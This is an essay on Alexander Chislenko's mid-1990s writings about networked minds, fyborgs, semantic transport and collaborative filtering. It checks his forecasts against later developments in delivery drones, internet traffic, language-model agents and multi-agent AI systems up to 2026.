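# Alexander Chislenko's "Networking in the Mind Age" and its forecast of a gradual human–machine merger

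## Chislenko, the Extropians and the idea of a "mind age" in the mid-1990s

"Networking in the Mind Age" is an essay from about 1996 by Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, a Russian-born technology writer who lived in Boston and belonged to the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists. Chislenko forecast that advanced minds would exist as patterns spread over networks, without permanent bodies. In a companion essay, *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture* (1997), he described how a gradual merger of people and machines would lead to this future. People would add more and more tools outside their bodies, the tools would take over more of the decisions, and each person would end up as a specialised part of a largely automated system.

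The full text of "Networking in the Mind Age" was not available, so this account of the essay relies only on quotations and summaries from later web pages. Ecstadelic's *Infomorph Commonality* quotes Chislenko as writing that systems increasingly depend on the "functional, rather than physical, proximity of their elements". Two parts of a system are functionally close when they work together, wherever they are. A clerk in Boston and an archive in Tokyo are close in this sense if they exchange data all day. Chislenko expected this change to transform what people mean by a person and to produce a community of "infomorphs", his word for advanced beings made of information. Their society would blend "a superliquid economy, cyberspace anarchy and advanced consciousness". "Superliquid" comes from liquidity, Chislenko's term for how easily a structure can move between physical carriers, change itself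 and combine with others.

Chislenko borrowed "infomorph" from Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man* (1991), where, as The Daily Omnivore's *Infomorph* (2012) explains, it means a single human mind copied into a computer. Chislenko used the word for something closer to an independent program, with no human original, and asked how human institutions would work for such beings. Democracy decides by counting bodies, which would be difficult if nobody had a fixed one. He also asked whether a court of infomorphs could issue a warrant to search a memory, whether the owner could keep that memory encrypted, and whether infomorphs would carry medical insurance against structural damage or just make regular backups.

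The companion essay ends with nearly the same picture, which is the best reason to read the two together. It describes the distant future as a mix of "a superliquid economy, cyberspace anarchy and distributed Artificial Intelligence". But Chislenko now had a reservation about Platt's word because it "assumes at least some functional identity", and he thought separate identities might dissolve altogether. If the usual dates are right, his views had become more radical within about a year.

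### Chislenko's work

Chislenko was born in 1959 and moved from Leningrad to Boston in 1989, according to the Transhumanism Wiki, which takes the move from his home page. By late 1996 he had a connection with Firefly Network, a company that made recommendations by collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. That November he forwarded a news item, *WWW/FWD: Electric Minds* (1996), to other Extropians, and his e-mail signature gave a Firefly address and telephone number next to his private ones. The signature does not show what he did at the company. He was also interested in collaborative filtering for its own sake, and the wiki singles out his early belief in it as one of the things worth remembering about him. He went on to work with internet start-ups and died in May 2000, at the age of 40.

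His essays are about where a person ends once technology has become part of that person. Chislenko coined "fyborg", short for "functional cyborg", for anyone who relies on technology outside the body, such as glasses or a mobile phone. In *Drifting Identities* he tried to put the question into mathematics. An object O moves along a path P through a phase space S, the space of all its possible states. An observer E is a function that maps S into a space I of identities, usually assigning the same identity to a large region of S. The object keeps its identity as long as its path stays inside one such region. Identity is therefore relative to the observer. Two observers can draw the regions differently and disagree about whether somebody who has changed a great deal is still the same person, without either being wrong about the facts.

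Another essay, "Intelligent Information Filters and Enhanced Reality", remained in circulation longer than most of his work because *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted it in 2013, thirteen years after his death. "Enhanced Reality" was his name for equipment that alters what a person perceives in real time. In the essay, he imagined smart glasses that would remove advertisements from view or give a long nose to anyone with a reputation for lying.

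Chislenko was calm about relations between people and their successors. The Transhumanism Wiki quotes him, without naming the source text, as saying that "representatives of consecutive evolutionary stages are rarely in mortal conflict". He noted that animals did not exterminate plants and cars did not eliminate pedestrians, and argued that members of each group feel most pressure from their own kind. He chose examples that favor his view, and the large animals that human hunters wiped out could support the opposite conclusion. Still, the remark fits a forecast in which machines arrive as extensions of people and so have no obvious moment to turn on them.

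### The Extropians

The Extropians formed around the magazine *Extropy*, first published in 1988, whose name was meant as the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Creed* describes its contents as a wild mix, from life extension and space exploration to machine intelligence, uploading (the transfer of a mind into a computer) and alternative social systems. The magazine's readers became a network of acquaintances. An e-mail list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, which had absorbed the paper magazine by 1997. Chislenko's companion essay appeared in *Extropy Online*. He used the e-mail list to work on his papers and complained in 1997 that he got too little criticism of them.

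The movement's leading figure was Max More, whom The Observer (1995) described as a pony-tailed 30-year-old from Bristol at the head of a mainly American group. The article made fun of the huge pectoral muscles Extropians expected in the future, but it conveyed their outlook fairly well. More told the paper, "No mysteries are sacrosanct, no limits unquestionable." Extropians saw environmental damage, death and big government as problems that ingenuity would solve. *The Extropian Creed* traces More's philosophy to Ayn Rand's hostility to the state and to Nietzsche, whose superman More explicitly equated with the "optimal Extropian".

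Chislenko shared the hostility to the state, or at least expected the state to fade. In the companion essay he argued that territorial powers arose when transport and messages were slow and expensive, and that cheap communication would end national sovereignty. The heroic individual fits his forecast less well. More wanted a self that grew without limit, but Chislenko suspected that a self that grew far enough would stop being the same self. He opens *Drifting Identities* by suggesting that this might be the ultimate limit to growth.

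### What a software agent was

Most programs of the mid-1990s acted only when a user gave a command. A software agent was supposed to pursue a person's interests on its own initiative. Chislenko distinguished tools from agents in the same way. Tools, in his account, are relatively passive extensions of a person that carry out designated tasks. Agents are extensions that understand what the person wants and act on it unprompted, choosing both the task and the method.

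Elsewhere in the essay he used the word more loosely. He wrote that a mousetrap is already an independent decision-making agent, because it carries out logic that its owner has delegated to it. Software agents are in principle the same thing, but more liquid, so they can work at a distance and copy themselves. But a mousetrap only applies one rule in one situation, with no understanding of anyone's interests. The two uses of the word are far apart, and his forecast depends a good deal on where between them the programs of his day fell.

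His real example was the remembrance agent, which Brad Rhodes and Thad Starner built at the MIT Media Lab. Chislenko described it as an active, external associative memory that memorises things that happen around its user and brings them up again when the user gets into a similar situation. The program acted on its own initiative, since the user did not have to ask or even know that there was something worth recalling. But it only chose what to bring up and when, and the user had to do everything after that. Chislenko saw something comparable in search engines and collaborative filtering, which could answer a request for a type of knowledge as well as for a particular item, and could suggest material that might interest somebody. All of these systems found things and made suggestions, but none carried out a long task for anyone.

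He was also thinking about what many such programs would do together. In *Some thoughts on multi-agent systems and "hyper-economy"* (1997), a message to the mailing list that November, he noted that people use different names (ecology, economy, society, organism, software) for systems that all consist of relatively autonomous parts. He admitted he still had a lot to read on the subject and asked for references.

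### Moravec's draft and Chislenko's reply

The phrase "mind age" in the title, which names the coming period in which the essay is set, had already been used for an unfinished book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The book was a sequel to his *Mind Children* (1988). Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* previewed the manuscript under the title *The Age of Mind*, when Bantam planned to publish it early in 1994. Bantam later cancelled it. By then Tom Easton, book columnist of the science fiction magazine *Analog*, had read a version titled *Mind Age: Transcendence Through Robots* and written a review, which he had to shelve. The review surfaced in April 1997, when Leitl (1997), in *FYI:psychoceramics*, forwarded it to the Extropians. Easton found the book stimulating and "not always convincing", though he doubted that anybody could be more convincing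 about leaps so far beyond existing machines.

The next day, in *FYI: H. Moravec update* (1997), also forwarded by Leitl, Moravec reported that he was rewriting the book for Oxford University Press. His editor there, Kirk Jensen, had disliked the title "Mind Age", finding it "too ambiguous", though Moravec did not explain the ambiguity. The new working title was *Robot, Being: mere machine to transcendent mind*. Moravec also wrote that robotics was suddenly getting results "after thirty years (!) of ho hum". The book eventually came out as *Robot*, while Chislenko's essay kept "Mind Age" in its title.

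Chislenko's own testimony comes close to settling whether he was answering Moravec. On 4 November 1997 Doug Bailey, a member of the mailing list, wrote that he had just finished *Mind Children* and proposed an improvement. Moravec's robots would slowly build up simulations of the real world so as not to start from scratch in each new situation. Bailey suggested that every robot send its simulation to a central database each night. In his reply (1997), in the thread *Moravec, "Intelligent" Robots, and a Central Robot Database*, Chislenko called this his favourite point and took it further. Knowledge servers would collect the robots' experiences, derive general methods from them and test these on a few machines. They would then either download the results into other robots as needed or do the thinking for them remotely. Each robot would be reduced to a "semi-intelligent and semi-autonomous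 front-end" of a global system.

Chislenko added that this had occurred to him about three years earlier, after he read "Moravec's next book on Mind Age". He had written a response that started from these considerations and put it on his website. No such book had been published by then, so he must have read a draft. This is consistent with the dates, because Moravec was in contact with the Extropians in the same period. More edited the proceedings of their first conference, which include Moravec's paper *The Age of Robots* (1994).

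Chislenko says he answered the Mind Age book with an argument about networks, but he does not give the title of his response. Judging from its title and subject, "Networking in the Mind Age" is very probably the essay he meant. If so, it began as a disagreement with Moravec over where the intelligence would be located. Moravec's subject was the robot itself, which in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* he expected to surpass humanity in mind and body in about fifty years. Chislenko moved most of the mind out of the robot and into the network behind it.

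### Date and versions

The same message dates the idea to about late 1994 and shows that the finished response was on the web by November 1997. The Daily Omnivore's date of 1996 falls within that span and is the best single date available, though a draft may well be older. The Transhumanism Wiki places Chislenko's essays between 1997 and 1999, but its chronology looks unreliable because it dates the companion essay to July 1999, and that essay has a 1997 copyright line. Perhaps the wiki's editors used the date of a later revision.

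The essay also appeared in German, as "Vernetzung im Zeitalter des Geistes" in the online magazine *Telepolis*. (*Geist* means spirit as well as mind, so the translation kept some of the ambiguity that had bothered Moravec's editor.) The March 2000 version of the Transhuman Page's *Intelligent and Distributed Systems*, a list of links maintained by the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, includes both the English text and the translation. Sandberg put the essay under "Distributed Intelligence", next to Gottfried Mayer-Kress's papers on global brains and a text on how the World Wide Web might develop into a "super-brain". He listed Nick Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?" separately, under "AI".

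## How people and software were expected to merge

Chislenko's fullest account of the merger, the companion essay of 1997, begins with evolution, which he described as a competition between systems, including ecologies and societies as well as organisms. To keep up with its rivals, a system has to perform more functions, which makes it more complex, and it has to integrate those functions so that they work together. Complexity and integration improve what a system already does, but it also needs liquidity to turn into something better.

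In the companion essay, liquidity means both a structure's independence from the material that carries it and its ability to change and recombine. Chislenko thought the first was very old, since waves and electric currents were "moving bits without moving atoms" billions of years ago. Crystals copy a pattern within one material, and living things pass their patterns on to separate bodies. Information technology can also move a structure between different materials and change its form along the way, as when a printed page becomes a file and then a voice. The ability to change and recombine matters because copying alone only produces more of the same.

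"Networking in the Mind Age" shares at least this part of the argument. Vikoulov, the futurist behind the Ecstadelic page, quotes a passage from it in which Chislenko writes of the "liberation of functional structures from material dependence" and expects infomorphs to complete that liberation.

### Why abilities leave the body

Integration conflicts with liquidity because tightly connected parts are hard to rearrange. Chislenko saw organisms as nature's compromise between the two. The parts of a body stay together and work closely, but bodies are temporary, and the ecology or society around them keeps regrouping.

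One body can do only so much, however. An animal with every useful function built in would have to carry all its equipment everywhere, even when it needed only one piece. It would also evolve slowly, since each function would matter less to its survival. As a made-up example, if an animal's success depends equally on ten functions, a 10% improvement in one raises its overall success by about 1%. With a hundred functions, the same improvement adds only 0.1%, so natural selection favors it much more weakly.

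Humans got around this by becoming what Chislenko called a generic core that accepts attachments. People can improve an axe without waiting for better arms to evolve. They can test each attachment separately, put it down when they don't need it, and divide work by carrying different ones. Skills also count as attachments, though more permanent ones. Chislenko called such a person a "dividual", and he thought that people had as a result come to base their self-worth on owning and using resources rather than on having a strong body. The latest attachments extend memory and intelligence, which he regarded as the main purpose of information technology.

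The premise of increasing complexity is loose as biology. Bacteria have stayed simple and thrived, and many parasites have become simpler by losing organs. Tapeworms, for example, have no gut and rely on their host's digestion, which is arguably what Chislenko describes. The argument about separate improvement is stronger because it requires only that people can change a tool faster than evolution can change a body, which nobody disputes.

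### The fyborg

In Chislenko's account, storage was the first natural function to move outside the body. People put aside spare food, then other materials and fuel, then representations of these things, such as money. Shared memory began with marks on stones and trees. By 1997, he thought, people already kept more materials, energy and value outside their bodies than inside.

The result is a fyborg, whose technology stays outside the body, unlike a cyborg, which physically combines biology and machinery. Chislenko expected external extensions to stay ahead of implants for a while because the human body has no clean internal interfaces for connecting devices, while hands, eyes and ears work with almost anything. Most implants of his day replaced something that had failed, such as a bone, and very few added a new ability.

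Chislenko thought that something outside the body could still be part of a person. He called a thermometer a "functional implant" because it measures the body's internal state from outside. He used the same term for the notes for the talk he was giving, which were part of the lecture but not of his body. He also imagined "pseudo implants", external tools that feel like natural abilities. For example, a filter might highlight your name on a page long enough to draw your eye but too briefly for you to notice the highlighting, so your name would seem to jump out at you.

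Chislenko called a technology a "wrapper" when it mediates all or most of a function's contact with the world. A walking stick helps a person walk, while a car wraps the whole task of travelling. Cooking similarly wraps digestion, because people rarely eat food that has not been cooked, cut, peeled or washed.

By these definitions, everyone is already extended by technology. Chislenko counted as technology anything intentionally designed, including concepts, and remarked that even a natural-looking human has a head full of artificial concepts. Being a fyborg therefore does little to distinguish people in the 1990s from those before them, so he had to look for novelty in how much the extensions did by themselves.

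### From handling tools to stating needs

Chislenko traced a progression from sticks and spears to weapons that act at a distance, then to fires and mills that keep working unattended, then to the mousetrap, which works while its owner sleeps, and finally to software agents.

The person's role changes too. People begin by finding and handling a tool, and later communicate with it. Ideally, Chislenko wrote, "we may just express our needs", and the tools would work out which of them could help and how. He compared this to compiling, the automatic step that turns a program written by a person into instructions a machine can run. The computer scientist David Gelernter had described software as "machines built out of nothing". Chislenko thought this was partly an illusion. People had always turned ideas into objects, but it took so much labour that it did not look like compiling. Computers do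 the work so easily, and with so little human help, that it seems to have vanished, leaving people to supply the blueprint.

This sequence jumps from tools like the mousetrap, whose owner has made the whole decision beforehand, to tools that receive only a need and have to make decisions their owner never considered. Someone who asks for a house without mice has not said whether poison is acceptable, and may have a cat. To get this right, the tool would have to know a lot about what the person values, and Chislenko looked for that knowledge in his theory of transport.

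### Physical, signal and semantic transport

Chislenko used "transport" to mean anything that brings resources to where they are useful. Physical transport began with animals moving around to find food, and vehicles later took over much of the work. He cited unsourced statistics that put transport at 40% of all economic costs, and thought the share might exceed 90% counting every change of location, down to data moving between a computer's processor and memory. His favourite fantasy was a city without traffic lights, where cars crossed junctions at 100 miles an hour and paid each other digital cash to change speed.

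Once better vehicles can carry goods almost anywhere, people have to know what to send and where. Signal transport, which includes the telephone and the internet, carries information about these resources, but eventually there are too many signals for anybody to sort. Each person understands only a few subjects, and specialists in different fields mostly do not know each other and use different words. Chislenko compared this to reproductive isolation in biology, where populations stop exchanging genes. For example, a dentist might need an adhesive that a boat-builder has used for years. A one-minute phone call could arrange delivery for the next day, but neither of them has any reason to call.

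Chislenko proposed semantic transport, in which the network itself would have to take account of what messages are about and decide what to store, where to store it and who should receive what. It would also pass information about the sources available at one centre of knowledge to another.

Chislenko expected people and tools to exchange roles. In the past, tools were small and specialised, and people provided the overall structure. In the advanced stage, people would specialise, and a "machine economy" would provide the general structure. People would serve as "semantic sensors" who assess the meaning and value of particular things, while machines organised the flow of knowledge between them. Machines would take this role because no individual can survey enough of the network to direct its traffic, even though people understand what the signals mean. The machines would not need to be more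 intelligent than people.

In a message to the mailing list that November about multi-agent systems, Chislenko gave a further reason for expecting machines to organise things. He noted that distance hardly matters in a digital network, and that copying an agent often takes fewer resources than running it. A human translator can translate an article more easily than teach somebody else to translate, whereas a computer can pass on the skill by copying a program. He therefore expected future intelligence to consist of highly specialised tools with very fast connections. Human specialists, who take years to train, would be at an obvious disadvantage in such a system, except in work that only they could do.

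### How collaborative filtering finds a value

The companion essay includes collaborative filtering among the early tools for semantic transport. Chislenko evidently thought the two belonged together, since he wrote a text called "Automated Collaborative Filtering and Semantic Transports". *Information Management*, an online list of links, includes that text and his proposal for sorting messages by their readers' ratings.

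In an invented example of the method, three people rate three films from 1 to 5, but Ann has not seen film C.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Cal | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The program first compares ratings for the films all three have seen. Each person's average for A and B is 3. Ann and Ben both rated A two points above their average and B two points below, so Ben gets a weight of +1. Cal did the opposite and gets −1.

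Next, the program looks at how far each rating of C departs from that person's average. Ben's 4 is one point above, or +1, and Cal's 2 is one point below, or −1. It multiplies each departure by the weight, adds the results and divides by the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. Ann's average then goes back in:

3 + [(+1 × +1) + (−1 × −1)] / (1 + 1) = 3 + 2/2 = 4

The predicted rating is 4. Cal's dislike of the film raises the prediction because Cal and Ann have opposite tastes. The same calculation gives 2 for a fourth person, Dee, who rated A and B as Cal did. An ordinary average of the two ratings of C would be 3 for everybody.

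A working system would need many more films. With only two in common, any two people will appear to agree perfectly or disagree perfectly, unless one of them gives both films the same rating. But even this small example shows why the method appealed to Chislenko. In the message on multi-agent systems, he complained that people can learn from an economy what a thing is worth in general, but very little about what it is worth to them. He wanted to supplement prices with a second kind of signal, a table of values instead of a single number, with an entry for each purpose and for each agent making the estimate. Ann's 4 and Dee's 2 would be two entries in such a table. He called a system with such signals a "hyper-economy", and named film recommendations, diets and insurance plans as possible uses.

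The program that produces Ann's 4 works only with numbers and has no information about any film's plot, actors or language. All the understanding comes from Ben and Cal, who watched C and formed an opinion, which makes them semantic sensors in the companion essay's sense. Chislenko hoped that hyper-economic systems would eventually store complex representations of people's interests and become a form of distributed artificial intelligence, with an "emerging self-awareness". The arithmetic alone does not lead there. A bigger table improves the predictions, but the program would need some other source of understanding to form an opinion of a film as Ben did.

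### Fluid identity and the functional soup

In the last part of the companion essay, Chislenko asked what would become of the person at the centre of all these extensions. He wrote that the things attached to a person's bones and the things that person owned, felt and controlled were once more or less the same, but that technology separates them. People can control things that they do not own and that are not attached to them, and somebody else may own part of a person's body or intelligence. The Australian performance artist Stelarc's pair of linked robotic suits, which Chislenko describes earlier in the essay as a new means of communication, illustrates this separation. A person walking in one suit could make the wearer of the other repeat every step, or each wearer could control half of the other's body.

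Chislenko expected trouble for the law because human rules depend on people staying recognisably the same. If someone committed a crime, made many copies of themselves and altered the original beyond recognition, it would be unclear whom a court should punish. A court that bans cameras might also have to restrict the visual memory of anyone who could turn part of their body into a camera.

Chislenko called the extreme case "death forward", in which a person changes so much and so fast that they lose their identity "in any reasonable sense of this word", although nothing has stopped working. He thought the most progress-minded individuals would go through this repeatedly and might have little interest in preserving their bodies. Their goals would drift too. An outside observer might describe the sequence of goals, which Chislenko called a "teleological thread", as one identity, but the beings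 themselves might feel differently.

Moravec had a similar idea but put more weight on compulsion. He argued that even after people achieve practical immortality, "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors and predators keep improving and anyone who wants to last must keep up with them. Robin Hanson, another member of the mailing list, quoted the passage there in May 2000. Chislenko's progress-minded individuals seem to change because they want to, but his own premise about competition points towards Moravec's harsher version, in which even people who would rather stay as they are have to change.

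Chislenko's "functional soup" goes further, to a world in which identities have dissolved completely. He came closest to describing a mechanism in his message on multi-agent systems, where he imagined future "personalities" as sets of limited contracts between components that plan, perceive, solve problems and act. Each component could work for many personalities at once, so that they shared "body parts" or took turns with them. If most components belonged to no personality in particular, it would be hard to say where one personality ended and the next began.

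Vikoulov also quotes Chislenko, without naming the text, as writing that the notion of a single self would not apply to such a system or to "any single robot", though it might apply to some subsystems. The mention of robots suggests that the quotation may come from the reply to Moravec. In another quotation of uncertain origin, Chislenko argues that only distributed systems have a chance of true immortality, because local damage does not destroy them. He gives ant colonies, ecologies and cultures as examples, though many ant colonies die out after losing their queen. This kind of immortality also does not extend to a system's members, who can all die while their culture survives.

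### Does the person stay in the resulting mind?

Chislenko argues plausibly in the companion essay that abilities will keep moving out of the body, but this does not mean that the person will move with them. A mousetrap can catch a mouse after its owner has died, because the owner's decision is built into the trap and it needs nobody until it has to be reset. Although people come to depend on their tools, the tools need people only for what they cannot yet do on their own.

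Chislenko's scheme leaves humans the job of judging value, but his own premise puts that job at risk. If functions leave the body whenever they can improve faster outside it, judgement should leave too. The film program already does some of this judging when it estimates Ann's opinion of C without asking her. Only Ann can finally settle whether she enjoyed the film, so a system that serves her will still need to hear from her occasionally. But that makes her a customer giving feedback rather than a participant in the system's work.

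Chislenko's view has some support in the extended mind hypothesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced in 1998. It holds that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind. Downes, a writer on learning and networks, links it to functionalism, which allows the same mental state to exist in neurons or in a computer. On this view, Chislenko's lecture notes could really have been part of his mind while he spoke. However, functionalism leaves open whose mind a given part belongs to, which is much harder to decide for a planner with forty users than for a set of notes with one.

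A networked mind may not need human members. In a 1995 forecast preserved by Elon University, Robert Epstein, founder of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, expected artificial intelligences to be in almost constant contact with each other. "You would be dealing with a world mind," he told Charles Platt, whose novel gave Chislenko the word "infomorph". Chislenko's own sketch of shared robot knowledge, in his message about Moravec, doesn't include people either, and the scheme would work the same way without any human–machine merger. So he could be right that intelligence will spread over networks but wrong that people will be part of it.

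Some of Chislenko's readers trust gradual change. On the personal page *Current Futurist Thought*, Mishka thanks him for showing how good such research could be, and redefines immortality as "an unlimited continuous process of progressive identity transformation". A self that changed fast enough would always keep up with the world. This would rule out a sudden break, but in the terms of *Drifting Identities*, a series of small steps can still leave the region that an observer counts as the same person.

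Chislenko does not seem to have expected people to last. In the passage about the single self that Vikoulov quotes, he writes that tomorrow's intelligent personalities will evolve from "philosophical systems, technological disciplines and software complexes". The list omits individual people, and he adds that present human cultures may leave few functional heirs because they depend too heavily on the peculiarities of human nature.

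## How the predictions about agents and networks turned out

Chislenko dated only a few of his predictions. The passages that later writers quote from "Networking in the Mind Age" contain no dates, so all the predictions in this table come from his companion essay. The dates count from that essay's publication in 1997.

| Prediction | Implied date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial robots "would be able to deliver small physical objects" | 2002–2007 | Right, but about a decade late |
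| "a dedicated link with high-quality video and audio into each home" | 2007–2017 | Mostly right in rich countries |
| "All further increase in data traffic will happen between the machines" | From then on | True only of some kinds of traffic |
| Traffic to people so small that it "may be delivered for free" | 2017–2027 | Wrong so far |
| "demise of territorial sovereignty and national states" | None | No sign of it |
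| "obsolescence of territorial wars in advanced economies" | None | Doubtful |

### Drones, bandwidth and borders

Chislenko thought flying robots would be easier to build than ground robots, which have to recognise what is in front of them, because there is little to bump into in the air. The remaining problems were finding a position and staying in contact, and he believed GPS and cellular modems had solved both, but this was premature. Until May 2000 the US government deliberately degraded the GPS signal for civilians, causing errors of up to about 100 metres, enough to deliver a parcel to the wrong street. Delivery drones also needed light batteries, cheap motion sensors and permission from aviation authorities to fly out of their operators' sight.

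The American company Zipline began regular drone deliveries of blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016, nine years after Chislenko's forecast period ended. Drone delivery of shopping took longer. Wing, a drone company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, had completed "well over one million commercial deliveries" by June 2026, according to its announcement in *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (sUAS News, 2026). By October, its service with Walmart was open to more than 3 million customers, or roughly one American in a hundred (Compton, 2026, *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities*). The drones carry up to five pounds (Holt, 2026, *Wing and Walmart are bringing drone deliveries to Denver and Seattle*), so the forecast's phrase "small physical objects" was accurate.

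Zipline had only 21 sites with Walmart, in Texas and Arkansas, when the retailer announced 300 more in November 2026, according to Daily Voice's *Walmart Increasing Drone Deliveries To Hundreds Of New Locations* (2026). The expansion should make the service available nationwide over several years, according to Silberstein's *Walmart more than doubles planned drone delivery sites* (2026).

Chislenko also expected people to use small aerial robots for spying, stealing, delivering drugs and "anonymous killing from the air", because the machines would be cheap and hard to trace. Smugglers now use drones to fly drugs into prisons, and both armies in Ukraine use cheap drones to kill soldiers.

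Chislenko based his prediction about bandwidth on the limits of the senses. He thought people were already taking in nearly as much as they could, so they would have no use for a faster link once the one into their home could fill their eyes and ears. Netflix began streaming films in 2007, and by 2017 a household with a good connection could watch several high-definition films at once. His prediction that "each home" would have such a link was too strong, since the International Telecommunication Union estimated that more than two billion people were still offline in 2025.

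Whether the later growth came from machines depends on whether one counts requests or data. The security company Imperva's *2025 Bad Bot Report* put automated programs at 51% of web traffic in 2024, the first time in a decade that they had overtaken people. But this kind of count includes every request equally, whatever its size. A two-hour film at 15 megabits a second comes to 13.5 gigabytes, as much data as a program would move by fetching 135,000 web pages of 100 kilobytes each. People watch a great deal of video, so they still account for most of the data the public internet delivers.

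The balance is different inside data centres. The network equipment maker Cisco forecast in 2018 that only about 15% of data-centre traffic would go to users by 2021, with the rest moving within or between the centres. Chislenko's prediction fits this traffic well. However, he was wrong to expect human demand to stop growing. Households also still pay for their connections, even if an extra film costs them nothing on an unlimited plan.

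His political prediction, that cheap communication would make borders irrelevant, was less accurate. Cables, data centres and the companies that run them are all on some state's territory, where a government can tax, inspect or close them. China blocks foreign websites, the European Union has applied its privacy law to companies abroad since 2018, and the delivery drones had to wait for national regulators.

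The claim about war is harder to judge because of the words "in advanced economies". Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a war over territory, but the International Monetary Fund classes neither country as an advanced economy. It does class Israel as one, and Israel has fought repeatedly in conflicts that involved control of land. No two advanced economies have gone to war with each other over territory since 1997. Such wars were also rare in the preceding fifty years, when international calls were expensive, so the peace between advanced economies is weak evidence for his explanation.

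Other Extropians made bolder forecasts. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, introduced a retrospective on dates that seven of them gave in 1995 for developments such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who had expected uploaded minds and the revival of frozen bodies by 2026, came last. Yet in 1986 he had forecast a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, and the Web appeared within that period. Chislenko's record is similar on a smaller scale. His predictions about communication links were the most accurate, and he did worse where a prediction depended on new airborne hardware or on governments giving way.

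### Language-model agents

Chislenko hoped that people would one day state their needs and leave the rest to their tools. Programs of the 1990s could not work this way because programmers had to decide in advance which kinds of requests and information sources each program would handle. A shopping agent might read prices from a fixed place on each shop's page and fail when a shop changed its layout. Programs from different makers could exchange information only if their developers had agreed on a vocabulary. Researchers designed common languages for agents, such as KQML, but these did not define the words used in a message. If one program filed an adhesive under dentistry and another under boats, someone still had to link the two entries.

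Large language models made much of this preparation unnecessary. By learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, they acquire a working knowledge of everyday life and many specialist vocabularies. A model can process a page its makers have never seen, and can usually recognise when a dentist and a boat-builder are describing the same glue.

A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and writes out an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes the next action, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer. For example, an agent asked to rid a house of mice can take into account that poison is dangerous to cats and ask whether a cat lives there.

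Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested how much paid work such agents can complete. They collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and gave each agent the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compared the agent's work with a professional's. The index is the share of projects on which they judged the agent's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

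This is far beyond what the remembrance agent could do. Still, an agent that scores 41.3% falls short on most projects, and a client who can't tell which ones would have to check them all. The index also tests only part of what Chislenko meant by an agent. His agents would choose the task as well as the method, but in each freelance project a client had already chosen the task and described it in writing.

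### Many specialists or many copies

Chislenko described two ways a network could be intelligent, and they have turned out differently. In his 1997 message on multi-agent systems, he expected highly specialised programs with very fast connections between them. In his reply about Moravec's robots, he relied instead on central knowledge servers that would teach the robots or think for them. He added that people were already working on parts of such systems, "as always, without understanding what they are doing".

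Chislenko's knowledge servers resemble present AI fairly closely. A company trains a large model in a data centre, often tries it on a limited group of users, and then lets people query it from millions of devices. A phone running a chatbot is a front end in the same sense as Chislenko's robots. The main difference is that his servers would learn from what robots did, while language models learned first from what people had written.

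The picture of many specialists also has defenders in Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), who argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that for many applications the best agents are already frameworks that divide work among several models. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) may arrive through societies of agents. They base this partly on the history of life, in which major steps such as multicellular bodies and human culture came from living things combining.

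Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call a similar possibility "patchwork AGI", where no single agent has general ability but a group does, because its members have complementary skills and can pass tasks to one another. Their economic argument for it is that the most capable model is too expensive for many ordinary jobs, so users will prefer cheaper, narrower models and need some way to route work between them.

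Chislenko himself remarked that programs can pass on a skill more easily than people can, which is a reason to expect less specialization among agents. If one model can learn law, chemistry and programming together, and copying it costs almost nothing, then a second model that knows only chemistry is worth using only if it is cheaper or has some unusual skill. Many teams of agents therefore consist of one model running many times with different instructions. These agents divide the labour, as Bratton and colleagues say, but they all have the same training.

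In September 2026, Anthropic said that a network of about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. If all of them ran throughout, they did about 20,000 hours of work, which would have taken one agent more than two years. The network clearly saved time, but it is less clear that it added intelligence, because each agent's knowledge of biology came from central training. A fair test would give one agent the same total computing time and see what it missed.

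How much the agents discovered is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the episode is weaker evidence for independent agents, though the parallel search would still have been useful.

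Agents also talk to each other without a common task, as on Moltbook, an experimental social network where AI agents post and reply. In *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026) compares parts of the internet to walking into a conversation without understanding who is talking or why, because "synthetic minds" are running accounts and addressing one another. Chislenko would probably have recognised this. But conversation alone is poor evidence of a collective mind, since agents can exchange thousands of messages without solving any problem that one of them could not solve alone.

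### The machine economy

Chislenko believed that by 1997 goods, energy and information already moved mostly among tools, "with humans, at best, overseeing the process". Online advertising later became a good example. While a web page loads, programs bid for the ad space on it and settle the sale in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to take part. But each program has one narrow job, and people built the market it works in.

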